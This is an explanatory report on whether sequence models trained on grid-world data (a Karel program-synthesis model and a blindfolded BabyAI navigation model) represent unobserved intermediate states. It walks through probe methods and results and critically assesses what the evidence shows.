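# Unobserved intermediate states in grid-world sequence models: what the evidence shows and what it does not

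## Background: grid worlds, sequence models and states the model is never shown

A grid world is a small artificial environment of square cells in which an agent moves and acts by fixed rules. Neural network researchers often turn a run through such a world into a sequence, such as a drawing of the starting grid followed by a list of actions, and train a model to predict each item from the items before it. The sequence usually doesn't show everything that happens in the run. If it gives only the start, the actions and perhaps the finish, then every situation the agent passes through on the way is an unobserved intermediate state. Some models trained like this still carry information about those states in their internal activity, and researchers disagree about what follows from that.

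Two experiments are central to this report. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2024) trained a language model on programs for a simulated robot called Karel. In *Emergence of Abstract State Representations in Embodied Sequence Modeling*, Yun, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained a "blindfolded" navigation model in BabyAI, a grid world whose agent follows written instructions such as "go to the grey key". The ideas behind both are easiest to follow in a much smaller world.

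### A four-by-four world

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) compare a grid world to a chess board in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. The agent always occupies one cell, and it can interact only with objects in that cell or move to one of the four adjacent cells. They use such a bare environment because it keeps the learning problem very simple and limits confounding factors. Grid worlds are also convenient for studying internal representations, because the experimenter can compute the true state at every step and compare it with what the network represents.

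Take a grid of four columns and four rows with a single wall:

```
row 4    .  .  .  .
row 3    .  .  .  .
row 2    ^  .  .  #
row 1    .  .  .  .
column   1  2  3  4
```

The caret marks the agent, which stands at (1,2), meaning column 1, row 2, and faces north. The wall fills (4,2). The agent has three actions. "Turn left" and "turn right" rotate it a quarter turn in place. "Move" takes it one cell in the direction it faces, unless the wall or the edge of the grid blocks it, in which case nothing changes.

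A state is everything about the grid world at one moment that, together with the rules, determines what happens next. Here it consists of the agent's cell, its direction and the wall's position. The wall never moves, so cell and direction are enough to tell states apart, and 15 open cells and four directions give 60 states. The contents of a state depend on the rules. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a grid in which the actions are up, down, left and right, so the cell alone is the state. In Karel, the agent can put down and pick up markers, so the state also includes the markers on the grid.

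A transition is one step of the world, written (state, action, next state). For example, turning right at the start is the transition from (1,2) facing north to (1,2) facing east. The 60 states and three actions give 180 transitions, which completely describe how the world behaves. A short rule generates them all. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) includes such a rule as code for MiniGrid, the software BabyAI is built on. The code numbers the directions 0 to 3. The action "right" adds one to the direction and returns to 0 after 3, and "forward" changes the position only if the cell ahead is inside the grid and contains neither wall nor lava.

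A trajectory is the full record of a run, alternating between states and actions from start to finish. Transitions in this small world are deterministic, meaning that a given state and action always lead to the same next state. The first state and the list of actions therefore determine the whole trajectory, so deleting every later state from the record loses no information.

### Three actions written out

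Let the agent start as drawn, at (1,2) facing north, and carry out "turn right, move, move".

| Point in the run | State | Does the sequence display it? |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (1,2), facing north | Yes |
| After "turn right" | (1,2), facing east | No |
| After the first "move" | (2,2), facing east | No |
| After the second "move" | (3,2), facing east | Only if the final grid is included |

The two middle states are undisplayed, but they are not unknowable. Anyone with the rules and a pencil can fill them in.

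How hard it is to recover the state from the actions depends on the world. In *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026), a walker steps left, right, up or down on a square lattice, and the sequence contains only these steps. The walker's position can be found by adding up the steps in any order. This doesn't work when the agent can turn, because the order of the actions then matters. The same three actions in the order "move, turn right, move" bring the agent to (2,3), while "move, move, turn right" leaves it at (1,4). The wall matters too, since an extra "move" at the end of the original run would have no effect. Recovering the state therefore requires a calculation that considers direction, position and obstacles together, either one action at a time or by an equivalent method.

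### Prediction, activations and probes

A sequence model works on tokens, the units into which its input is divided. Jin and Rinard, for example, use one token for each cell of the grid, row by row. In that format, the drawing above takes 16 tokens, followed by three action tokens. In next-token prediction, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "turn right, move", it might give 0.6 to "move" and 0.2 to each of the turns. If the recorded next action is "move", the loss at that point is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51, and training adjusts the model's weights to reduce such losses. The cell (2,2) appears nowhere in this calculation. A model that tracks the agent therefore has the same loss as one that reaches the same probabilities by a statistical shortcut.

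The models in question are mostly transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. A transformer keeps a vector, that is, a list of numbers, at each token's position and passes it through a stack of layers. As *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out, each layer adds two things to the vector:

vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention update + feed-forward update

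The attention update uses the vectors at earlier positions, so information about the starting grid can reach the position of the latest action. The feed-forward update comes from a small network that works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token. These vectors are the model's activations. Many papers call them "hidden states", which can be confused with the states of the grid.

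An activation vector is a list of hundreds of unlabelled numbers (768 in the BabyAI model). To test whether the agent's direction can be recovered from it, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property of the world from the activations. They first run the trained model on many sequences, save the activations at chosen positions, and use the simulator to work out the true state at each position. They then train the probe on these pairs of activations and states, and test it on sequences that were not in its training set. The model never receives the simulator's states.

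A linear probe for direction computes four scores, one for each of north, east, south and west. Each score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector plus a constant, and the highest score is the prediction. Other probes are neural networks with one or two hidden layers, which can pick up combinations that a weighted sum misses. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) bases its definition of "world model" on probes of this kind, but requires the probe to come from a class of simple functions fixed in advance. Without that limit, a successful probe would show only that the activations had preserved enough information to reconstruct the state, which is largely a fact about the input. In a grid world, for example, a vector that merely copied the starting grid and the action list would contain everything a powerful enough probe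 needed.

### Four senses of "unobserved"

Papers use "unobserved", "hidden" and "unseen" for situations that differ a good deal.

| Sense | What training provides | In the four-by-four world |
|---|---|---|
| Absent from this sequence's input | The start and the actions; another sequence may display the same state | (2,2) facing east is missing from the run above, but another run starts there |
| Absent from the training text, though familiar in kind | Many grids, but never the one that results at this stage of a run | Grids appear only before and after runs of six or more actions, so no text displays the result of "turn right, move" on its own |
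| Hidden as input, supplied as a target | The start and the actions go in; training corrects the model's answer about the state | After "turn right, move" the correct output is "(2,2), facing east" |
| A transition never sampled | Plenty of other transitions, but not this one | No run contains a left turn made at (2,2) while facing east |

The BabyAI model belongs in the first row. Its input is the starting layout, the instruction and the actions so far, without the layouts in between. However, Yun and colleagues also supplied the last layout before success in half of the training cases.

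The Karel model fits the second row. Its training text consists of input grids, output grids and programs, and leaves out the grids that arise while a program runs. Every program in the text has at least six operations, so the text never presents a grid as the result of five or fewer operations. An identical grid might still appear by coincidence, and in a world of only 60 states it certainly would, but the text would not link it to a starting grid and a short run of actions.

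*Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (Detkov and Thomson, 2026) gives examples of the other two by comparing two ways of training on the same paths. Under "next-state" training, the input alternates states and actions, and the model predicts each new state with the earlier states in its input. Under "compositional" training, the input is the first state followed only by actions, but the model is still trained to predict the resulting state at every step, so the intermediate states appear in the loss but not in the input. This affects what a probe can prove. Li and colleagues call a world model "emergent" only if no simple function could compute it from the network's output, because a network trained to output the state will almost unavoidably represent it. The Karel and BabyAI models are trained to output program tokens or actions, so their task does not force them to represent the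 state in this way.

Detkov and Thomson also remove some transitions from training altogether, choosing only those that the remaining transitions determine. Suppose no run includes the left turn at (2,2) from east, but training does include the right turn at (2,2) from north to east. If turning left always undoes turning right, the missing turn must end at (2,2) facing north. A model can infer this only by learning how the two actions relate.

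A fifth usage, common in robotics and reinforcement learning, is best kept separate from these. *BabyAI* (2018) describes the environment's default form, in which the agent sees seven by seven cells in the direction it faces, except where walls and closed doors block its view. The agent sees only part of the grid at a time but gets a new view at every step, whereas the blindfolded model receives the whole grid once and nothing after that.

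Results about states that are unobserved in one sense do not carry over to states that are unobserved in another. If a model names the correct state after training on many corrected answers, that is not evidence that a model trained on actions alone would represent that state at all. A model may track its position without error along paths made up of steps that were common in training, yet fail on a step that training left out. A model that fills in a missing left turn when its task is to output the next state may not perform the same calculation when its task is to output the next action.

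### Five questions about a readable state

Even if a probe recovers "(2,2), facing east" from a model's activations after "turn right, move", and the model was never shown that outcome in training, five questions are still open.

1. Who computes the state, the model or the probe? The activations may encode the state itself. Or they may hold only a list of the starting grid and the actions so far, while the probe, which had the correct answers to learn from, has learned to execute the list. Jin and Rinard call this rival explanation the syntactic record hypothesis.

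2. Is the state inferred or recalled? If some training sequence began from the same grid, ran the same two actions and displayed the outcome, the model could have stored that outcome and retrieved it later. Jin and Rinard name this the retrieval hypothesis. Inference would mean applying the effects of "turn right" and "move" to a case for which no stored answer exists.

3. Does the model use the state? Li and colleagues imagine a network whose activations fall into two parts, one containing a world model and the other supplying everything that the later layers work with. A probe would succeed on that network and explain nothing about its output. The natural test is an intervention: edit the activations so that they encode north in place of east, and check whether the predictions change to match.

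4. How complete is the state? Predicting one token can take less than the full state. If the recorded agents all head for a target in column 4, an agent facing east with a clear cell ahead will usually move, whether it stands in column 1 or column 2, and a model could predict the action without telling the two apart. The grid-walker paper makes the general point that knowledge of the world state suffices to predict a walk's whole future but is more than the next step requires. A probe, for its part, tests only for the features that its designer thought to include.

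5. Is it coherent? From (1,2) facing north, "turn right, move, turn left, move" and "move, turn right, move, turn left" both end at (2,3) facing north. Whatever is possible after one route is possible after the other, so a model with a consistent map should allow the same continuations after both. Failures on such comparisons are harder to interpret than they look. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, argue that learning the structure of an environment and navigating it reliably are distinct achievements, which would mean that an impossible route can come from a sound map badly used.

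## The Karel experiment: reading program states from a language model

Karel is a teaching language from the 1970s that Stanford, where it was developed, still uses in its introductory programming course. It later became a standard benchmark in program synthesis, the study of systems that write programs from examples of what the programs should do. It suited Jin and Rinard because a Karel program run on a given grid passes through exactly one sequence of states.

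### The training text

The grids have eight rows and eight columns. Each cell is empty or contains an obstacle, some markers or the robot, which appears as an arrow pointing in the direction it faces. Jin and Rinard kept five operations:

| Operation | Effect |
|---|---|
| move | The robot advances one cell in the direction it faces, unless an obstacle blocks it |
| turnRight | The robot turns a quarter turn to the right |
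| turnLeft | The robot turns a quarter turn to the left |
| putMarker | The robot adds a marker to its cell, up to a maximum of ten |
| pickMarker | The robot removes a marker from its cell, if there is one |

The researchers left out Karel's loops and conditionals, so every program is a plain list of operations, each of which produces exactly one new state. The robot's arrow covers any markers on its cell, and the researchers ignore these markers when checking whether a program is correct.

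The training set contains 500,000 randomly sampled programs of 6 to 10 operations, each run on five randomly generated starting grids. The text for each program lists the five pairs of input and output grids, with one token per cell, followed by the program. The ten grids have 64 cells each and take up 640 tokens, while the program has at most ten operations, so the text is almost all grids, none of which come from partway through a run.

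The researchers trained a transformer with 350 million parameters on this text. It used the architecture of CodeGen, a family of language models for code, but started from untrained weights, so it had never processed English, Python or any other text that might explain what "turnRight" means. Training covered about 2.5 billion tokens, or nearly six passes through the data, and took around eight days on a single graphics processor. The MIT News article *LLMs develop their own understanding of reality as their language abilities improve* gives the number of puzzles as over a million, but 500,000 fits the other figures better. Six passes through 500,000 texts allow about 830 tokens per text, while a million texts would allow only about 415, too few for ten grids.

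The researchers tested the model on 10,000 new sets of five input-output grid pairs, which they made with programs of 1 to 10 operations. The model receives each set and writes a program one operation at a time, always choosing the operation it gives the highest probability (greedy decoding). A program is correct if it turns all five inputs into the corresponding outputs, even if it differs from the reference program used to make the grids. Generative accuracy is the percentage of correct programs.

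### One program traced by hand

Suppose that the robot starts in column 2, row 3, facing north, and that there is an obstacle at (5,3). All other cells are empty. The program is "turnRight, move, putMarker, move, move, turnLeft". Row 3 then looks like this before and after the run, with "m" for a marker:

```
column        1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8
input grid    .  ^  .  .  #  .  .  .
output grid   .  .  m  ^  #  .  .  .
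```

| Step | Operation | Robot | Offset from start | Facing an obstacle? | Does the text show this state? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | (2,3), north | none | No | Yes, as the input grid |
| 1 | turnRight | (2,3), east | none | No | No |
| 2 | move | (3,3), east | 1 east | No | No |
| 3 | putMarker | (3,3), east | 1 east | No | No |
| 4 | move | (4,3), east | 2 east | Yes | No |
| 5 | move | (4,3), east | 2 east | Yes | No |
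| 6 | turnLeft | (4,3), north | 2 east | No | Yes, as the output grid |

The fifth operation has no effect because the obstacle blocks the robot. A program without that operation would be just as correct on this grid, but it would leave the robot one cell short on a grid with no obstacle there. Each text therefore contains five pairs, and a program has to work on all of them, which rules out many that succeed on one grid by luck.

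*Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024), a follow-up paper, gives a possible reason why a model trained to predict the next token would keep track of states that the text never shows. If the robot is one cell short of its place in the output grid, the next operation is probably "move". In the example, the robot is at (3,3) after "putMarker", and the output grid has it at (4,3). A model that knew both positions could make a good guess at the next token, but the text shows only the position in the output grid.

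### From activations to an abstract state

Every 4,000 training batches, or about 5% of the run, Jin and Rinard had the model write programs for the grids in the training and test sets. At each operation, they saved the model's activations and ran the unfinished program on the five input grids to get the true states.

The researchers averaged these activations over the transformer's layers, leaving a single list of 1,024 numbers. This makes probing simpler, but it hides which layers hold the information and may dilute anything that only a few of them encode. Dilution is a realistic concern. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) probed each layer separately in language models that were editing real software. They found that properties of the code, such as whether it passed its tests, were generally easiest to read in the middle layers and hardest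 in the first.

Jin and Rinard trained three kinds of probe on 100,000 of the saved examples: a linear probe and two small neural networks called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). The 1-layer MLP has a hidden layer of 256 units, and the 2-layer MLP adds another hidden layer of 1,024 units.

The probes predict the robot's direction, its offset from its starting cell, and whether it faces an obstacle. Together these features make up the abstract state, a term from abstract interpretation, which analyses programs by tracking simplified versions of their values, such as whether a number is negative, zero or positive. The abstract state here leaves out the markers, so it is the same at steps 2 and 3 of the example, even though the robot puts down a marker between them.

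To summarise a probe's performance, the researchers take the geometric mean of its accuracies on the three features and call the result the semantic content:

semantic content = (direction accuracy × position accuracy × obstacle accuracy)^(1/3)

For states reached after one operation, for example, the 2-layer probe on the fully trained model had accuracies of 89.1% for direction, 93.3% for position and 79.5% for the obstacle. The semantic content is the geometric mean of these, (0.891 × 0.933 × 0.795)^(1/3), or about 87.1%. The linear probe had 46.7%, 85.0% and 73.7% on the same states, which gives about 66.4%. A weak feature lowers a geometric mean more than it lowers an ordinary average, but the mean still doesn't show which feature is weak. For the linear probe, the weakest is direction, which it gets wrong more often than right.

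Semantic content also has no fixed chance level. With four directions, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, but a trained probe learns which states are common. Only "move" can change the robot's cell, so if the first operation were random, guessing that the robot hasn't moved would be right at least 80% of the time. The linear probe's 85.0% for position is therefore less impressive than it looks. The percentages mean little without a comparison. The paper's main comparison is with probes trained on altered meanings of the operations, which a later section examines.

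### What "current" means

The model computes a vector of activations, uses it to choose an operation, and only then receives that operation as input for the next step. Jin and Rinard pair the vector with the state that results from the chosen operation. They call this the current state, but it depends on an operation that the model had not yet received as input when it computed the vector.

Suppose the model in the example has written "turnRight, move, putMarker" and is about to write "move". The "current" state is then (4,3) facing east, with an obstacle ahead. The operations already written lead to the state (3,3) facing east, which the paper counts as one step in the past.

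The model chooses its next operation using the activation vector, so the vector must contain enough information to determine that operation. A probe can combine this information with the state reached so far to predict the next state. But when the researchers made the model follow the random reference programs instead of its own choices, semantic content was lower by the end of training, especially for current and future states. They explain that the next operation of a random program is partly unpredictable, so no vector computed in advance could fully determine the state it leads to. The figures for the "current" state therefore test whether the activations encode where the robot is about to be, rather than where it is after everything the model has read.

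### Three phases of training

Jin and Rinard divide the training run into three phases, based on how correct and varied the generated programs were and on the model's perplexity on the reference programs. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, and is calculated as *e* raised to the power of the average loss per token.

In the first half of the run (the "babbling" phase in the paper), the model wrote very repetitive programs. About 20% of the way through, it answered every specification with nine "pickMarker" operations in a row. Generative accuracy stayed at around 10%. It was above zero probably because doing nothing is sometimes a correct answer. For instance, if the reference program is a single "putMarker", the robot covers the new marker, so the input and output grids look the same.

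Between 50% and 75% of the way through the training run, the model's programs became much more varied and perplexity on the reference programs fell, but accuracy rose only from 10% to 25%. The researchers call this phase syntax acquisition. In the last quarter, which they call semantics acquisition, variety hardly changed but accuracy rose steeply to 92.4%. These names are an interpretation of the curves, and "syntax" applies only loosely, because any list of the five operations is a valid program and the researchers allowed the model to output only program tokens.

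The trained model's programs differed systematically from those in its training data. They were shorter on average than the reference programs, and the model's perplexity stayed higher on the reference programs than on its own. Random programs contain wasted steps, such as a left turn straight after a right turn, and the model learned to write programs that satisfy the grids with few of them.

Semantic content fluctuated during babbling, but this has little to do with understanding. When every program consists of "pickMarker", the robot never moves or turns, and that is all a probe has to learn. All three probes performed worst during the second phase, as the programs became more varied, and improved steadily during the third.

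### What the probes recovered

The table shows the semantic content at the end of training for states up to two steps before and after the "current" one. The last row is a baseline that takes the true current state from the simulator and predicts that it will not change.

| | 2 steps back | 1 step back | Current | 1 step ahead | 2 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 64.2 | 64.4 | 63.2 | 61.1 | 60.1 |
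| 1-layer MLP | 82.8 | 83.6 | 79.1 | 75.1 | 72.5 |
| 2-layer MLP | 85.4 | 85.6 | 82.3 | 79.2 | 77.3 |
| Repeat the true current state | | | 100.0 | 83.9 | 75.6 |

All three probes score highest one step back, at the state that follows from the operations already in the text, as one would expect if the model tracks the robot and the remaining uncertainty is about what comes next. But the gap between the probes is large, with the 1-layer MLP scoring about 16 points higher than the linear probe on the current state. These percentages don't show whether the activations encode the abstract state in a form that weighted sums can't pick up or the larger probes work out part of the answer themselves.

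Jin and Rinard put much weight on the finding that semantic content for the current state and generative accuracy rose together over the second half of training. The correlation had an R² of 0.904 for the linear probe, 0.886 for the 1-layer MLP and 0.821 for the 2-layer MLP (p < 0.001 in each case). An R² of 0.904 means that a straight line accounts for about 90% of the variation in accuracy.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The researchers describe a single training run and report no repeats from other random starting weights. Their R² and p-values are consistent with each other only if each regression used nine checkpoints. Those checkpoints are successive versions of the same improving model, so they violate the independence that p-values normally assume. Any two quantities that rise fairly steadily over the second half of a run will correlate strongly, even if one of them is just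 the number of batches completed.

A separate model gives the result some support. The first version of the work, *Evidence of Meaning in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023), used a million programs of 1 to 8 operations and probed only for direction, with a linear probe. Semantic content started at 25%, the level expected from guessing, and rose with the model's generative accuracy (R² = 0.968 across training), which ended at 96.4%. This is not a replication of the 2024 run because the data and the measure differ, and the two sets of figures shouldn't be mixed. But it makes it less likely that the pattern was an accident of one set of starting weights. *Latent Causal Probing* probably doesn't add a third case, since its model appears to be the 2024 one, with the same size, training length and final accuracy.

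### Does the model encode states before it reaches them?

In the 2024 paper's boldest claim, Jin and Rinard conclude from the two right-hand columns of the table that the model encodes information about "what it *intends* to say" before it generates it. Their reasons are that the baseline loses accuracy faster than the probes as the target moves into the future, and that two steps ahead, the 2-layer probe is more accurate than the baseline.

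One step ahead, however, every probe scores below the baseline, which assumes that nothing changes. The best probe reaches 79.2, against 83.9 for the baseline. Two steps ahead, the 2-layer probe beats the baseline by 1.7 points (77.3 against 75.6), but the 1-layer and linear probes still score below it. The raw comparison alone would therefore support the claim with only one probe, and by a small margin.

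But the comparison also puts the probes at a disadvantage, because the baseline starts with the exact current state from the simulator, whereas a probe has only the activations. The 2-layer probe reads the current state with 82.3% accuracy. If it just repeated that reading for later steps, and its errors were unrelated to whether the state changes, it would score roughly 0.823 × 0.839, or 69%, one step ahead and 0.823 × 0.756, or 62%, two steps ahead, plus a little for wrong answers that later happen to become right. The real probe scored 79.2% and 77.3%. This calculation is crude, but it suggests that the activations contain information about later states beyond a noisy copy of the current one.

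The 2023 version has a more direct test. Three of the five operations leave the robot's direction unchanged, so a predictor given only the current direction should be right about 60% of the time one step ahead. Jin and Rinard found that such a predictor could score at most 62.2% one step ahead and 40.7% two steps ahead. In cases where the probe had read the current direction correctly, probes for the future direction were right 68.4% of the time one step ahead and 61.0% two steps ahead.

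The 20-point gap at two steps is hard to dismiss as noise, but two features of the test inflate it. The probe's scores come from a selected group of cases, perhaps the easier ones, while the predictor's come from the whole test set. The programs were also very short, averaging about 1.6 operations in the 2023 model's outputs, so a state one or two steps ahead was often the final state, which the prompt shows as the output grid.

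The same problem affects the 2024 results to a lesser degree. A model with the destination in its prompt can encode information about where the robot will be in two steps without having selected the operations that will take it there. Similarly, when a person walks towards a visible target, their position in two steps is fairly predictable even if they choose each step as they go.

*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024), a study of ordinary language models, names the two alternatives. Under "pre-caching", a model computes features that are no use for the next token so that it can use them for later ones. Under "breadcrumbs", the features that are best for the next token happen to be the ones that later tokens need too. The study found little pre-caching in small models such as GPT-2 and more in larger ones.

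The breadcrumbs explanation could apply in Karel because the distance still to cover helps a model choose the next operation and also helps a probe predict the robot's later positions. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) describe another way such features can arise, which they call circuit sharing. A transformer applies the same weights at every position in a sequence, so a feature it learns because it is useful at one position can also appear at positions where it has no immediate use. Nobody has tested which of these mechanisms produced the Karel result.

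The evidence therefore supports the modest claim that the activations contain some information about states the program has not reached. "Intends" suggests a plan that guides the choice of operations, and a probe can't establish that such a plan exists. More recent work on larger models doesn't establish one either. Silva and colleagues used probes to predict, with above-chance accuracy, whether an agent's code would pass its tests about 25 steps later. They compared these probes with probes trained on shuffled answers, which is a good check that the signal is real. But half of their runs contained two edits or fewer, so the outcome 25 steps later will often have been the same as the current one. A probe could also beat chance if the model encoded only how hard the task was.

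### Limits of the design

The output grids in the prompt also make the results for current states harder to interpret. The last state of every correct program is the output grid, so the average semantic content includes some states the model has been shown. The output grid also narrows down where the robot could be at earlier steps. Jin and Rinard raise a related problem in their follow-up. Because the model has both the starting and final grids, its activations can reflect the real effects of the operations through the prompt, and not only through training. They had already run some tests with empty output grids in the 2024 paper, and the follow-up replaces each output with a copy of the input. Those tests are relevant to whether the model or the probe works out the state.

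The researchers also didn't probe for the complete state of the grid. They never tested whether the activations encode how many markers lie on each cell, although two of the five operations only change those numbers. The model must handle markers somehow, because matching the output grids requires putting them in the right places. It could do that by comparing the input and output grids directly, without keeping a running count. The abstract state also doesn't contain enough information to determine its own next value. After a turn, whether the robot faces an obstacle depends on the map, so tracking even the three probed features requires information from the input grid.

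The results leave open whether the model uses the states it encodes. Semantic content rose alongside accuracy, which could mean that the model relied on the encoded states or that training improved both separately. Rinard told MIT News that the results were consistent with the model using its internal states to solve the puzzles, but that the experiments "are not designed to answer this next question". In the same article, Jin named the very simple programming language and the relatively small model as further limits.

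## The BabyAI experiment: navigation without seeing the board

The Karel prompt always contains the final grid, so it's hard to tell how much of an intermediate state the model tracked and how much it inferred from that grid. Yun and colleagues withheld the final grid when they tested their blindfolded navigation model.

The question came from work on decision making, where researchers had begun to train transformers to predict each action in records of successful behaviour. These models performed well, but they might have relied on "surface statistics", meaning correlations between a context and the next action, without tracking what was happening in the environment. Researchers had already found board positions in the activations of a model trained only on Othello moves. But Othello always starts from the same position, whereas BabyAI layouts are random, so a model has to combine the actions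 with a board that is new to it.

### Two levels of difficulty

Yun and colleagues used two BabyAI levels. GoToLocal is a single room on an eight-by-eight grid whose outer ring is wall, which leaves 36 cells for the agent and eight objects. The instruction names one object to reach, and only the agent moves. MiniBossLevel has a nine-by-nine grid divided into four rooms with lockable doors. Its instructions can combine several tasks, such as opening a red door and then putting a key next to a ball, so objects can move too.

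For each level, the researchers generated one million training trajectories with BabyAI's built-in bot, and kept only runs that completed the task.

### What the blindfolded model receives

The researchers trained two kinds of transformer, each with six layers and eight attention heads. The Complete-State Model receives the layout at every step. The Missing-State Model, the blindfolded one, receives only the first. If g is the instruction, s a layout and a an action, they predict the next action from these inputs:

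Complete-State: P(aₜ | g, s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …, aₜ₋₁, sₜ)

Missing-State: P(aₜ | g, s₁, a₁, a₂, …, aₜ₋₁)

Half of the training cases also included the last layout before success, which the second formula leaves out. Yun and colleagues added it because the model otherwise had too little information to work out what the instructions meant. In GoToLocal, that layout shows the agent close to its target, which would help a model connect the words "grey key" with an object on the board. In the tests, the model received only the starting layout.

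The model saw more of the board during training than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract lists only the initial layout, the instruction and the actions as training data, but the model also got examples that combined a starting board and a list of actions with a much later board. The layouts in the middle of a run stayed hidden, though a layout near the end of a short run can look like one from the middle of a longer run.

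The BabyAI model also compresses the board. A small convolutional network turns the whole board into one vector, which is the transformer's only source of information about the starting layout. In Karel, by contrast, each cell has its own token, so the transformer can look up a single cell.

### How the probe works and what it measures

The probe is a two-layer neural network that predicts the layout resulting from an action, using the activations at that action's token. After "turn right, move", for example, it predicts the board after the move from the vector at "move". This is a cleaner target than the "current" state in the Karel experiment, because it follows entirely from actions the model has already received.

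Yun and colleagues trained the probes on the same million trajectories as the models, and collected another 100,000 each for validation and testing. They left out the first step, when the model's input includes the true layout. For each measure, they report the best result among the six layers.

Location accuracy is the percentage of cases in which the probe picks the agent's exact cell. For objects, the researchers use mean average precision (mAP), because a probe could get most cells right by answering "empty" everywhere. To calculate average precision for keys, one ranks the cells by how strongly the probe predicts a key in each. At each real key, one calculates the share of cells ranked so far that contain keys, and then averages these shares. If there are two keys and the probe ranks them first and third, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/3)/2, or about 83%. The mAP is the mean over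 all object types, or over all colours, so a rare type counts as much as empty floor. The researchers calculate it for the whole board and for the three-by-three area around the agent.

None of these measures covers the direction the agent faces, so the experiment doesn't show how well the activations encode that part of the state.

One baseline repeats the initial board as if nothing had happened since. The other is the same kind of probe trained on a transformer with random weights, to check that the information comes from training and not from the input alone.

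### Results in the single room

The GoToLocal results are as follows, with accuracy for location and mAP for the other columns:

| | Agent's location | Types, whole board | Colours, whole board | Types near agent | Colours near agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the initial board | 7.4 | 82.2 | 80.1 | 39.8 | 23.2 |
| Missing-State, random weights | 10.2 | 24.4 | 19.7 | 47.8 | 31.8 |
| Missing-State, trained | 99.5 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 75.2 | 75.1 |
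| Complete-State, trained | 97.8 | 56.6 | 48.5 | 84.4 | 83.4 |

The location result is the strongest in the study. The probe identifies the agent's cell almost every time, while predictions from the initial board are correct in only 7.4% of cases. A probe on a transformer with random weights scores 10.2%, so nearly all of the accuracy depends on training the transformer.

The probe also does much better than the initial board on the area around the agent, by about 35 points for types and 52 for colours. The random network scores higher than the initial board here, with 47.8 for types and 31.8 for colours, so the gain from training is about 27 points for types and 43 for colours.

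On the whole board, the trained model scores below a baseline that repeats the initial board. The baseline scores 82.2 for types and 80.1 for colours, about 18 and 13 points above the probe. Yun and colleagues expected it to be strong because so little of the board changes. In GoToLocal, only the agent's starting cell and the cell it now occupies can differ from the initial board. The six object types are presumably floor, wall, key, ball, box and agent. A prediction that was perfect on the first five and 7% right on the agent would average about 84%, close to the baseline's 82.2.

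By the same reasoning, copying the initial board and moving the agent to its correct cell would score nearly 100%. The Missing-State Model receives the initial board, and the agent's cell can be recovered from its activations with 99.5% accuracy. Its low score on the whole board must therefore come mostly from the probe's failure to recover the objects that never move.

### Where the rest of the board goes

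Part of the loss happens before the transformer. Yun and colleagues also probed the single vector into which the Complete-State Model's convolutional network compresses each layout. Even when the network received the true current board, the probes scored only 73.0 for types and 78.7 for colours, lower than repeating the initial board would score. They treat these scores as an upper bound, against which the blindfolded model's 64.4 and 67.4 look considerably better.

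The same test on the Missing-State Model's vector for the initial board gave 41.7 for types and 46.6 for colours. The transformer's activations score about 20 points higher on both. Yun and colleagues conclude that carrying the initial state forward isn't enough to explain the result, "even for the global board information". This is true of the compressed vector, but an exact copy of the initial board would have beaten the transformer. The extra points also need not come from tracking, because the transformer may put the information into a form that the probe can read more easily. The actions can also give information about the objects. For example, if a bot told to find the grey key heads east, its move shows roughly where the key is.

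The Complete-State Model receives the current board at every step, yet its activations contain less information about the whole board than those of the Missing-State Model, which receives only the starting board. They contain more information only about the area near the agent. Yun and colleagues suggest that because the Complete-State Model can access the current board whenever it needs to, its activations at the action tokens can mainly represent the surroundings that matter for the next step. The differences between layers fit this explanation, because information about the whole board decreases from the lower to the higher layers of the Complete-State Model but increases in the Missing-State Model. However, the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the Missing-State Model trained for 100 passes through the data and the Complete-State Model for 50.

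### Four rooms and movable objects

MiniBossLevel gives the same result for location and a weaker one for colour.

| | Agent's location | Types, whole board | Colours, whole board | Types near agent | Colours near agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the initial board | 19.1 | 78.5 | 85.1 | 34.9 | 24.2 |
| Missing-State, random weights | 15.8 | 26.3 | 32.5 | 49.9 | 35.2 |
| Missing-State, trained | 99.0 | 61.6 | 41.1 | 74.7 | 47.1 |
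| Complete-State, trained | 99.7 | 66.9 | 44.4 | 98.5 | 71.9 |

For colours on the whole board, the trained model scores only about nine points more than the random one and less than half the initial board's score. The Complete-State Model does hardly any better, so the blindfold can't be the main reason for the low score. Near the agent, however, the blindfold lowers the score by about 24 points for types and 25 for colours.

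This level could have been a harder test of tracking, because when the agent carries a key into another room, a model that follows the state has to update the key's position as well as the agent's. But the measures combine objects that moved with objects that didn't, so they don't show whether the model does this.

### Taking away the instruction, then the board

Yun and colleagues also trained GoToLocal models without instructions. The blindfolded model's location accuracy fell from 99.5% to 88.1%, and its score for types on the whole board fell from 64.4 to 44.3. The colour score fell furthest, from 67.4 to 21.4, barely above the 19.7 for random weights.

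Colour was probably lost because, without instructions, it no longer helps with the task. A grey key and a red key block the agent's path equally well, and colour matters for predicting the next action only when the instruction asks for one of them. The researchers say instead that colour information occurs only in the instructions, but the starting layout also gives the colour of every object. A model can also score poorly on information that it was given. Without instructions, the Complete-State Model's location accuracy was only 72.2%, although it received the agent's position at every step.

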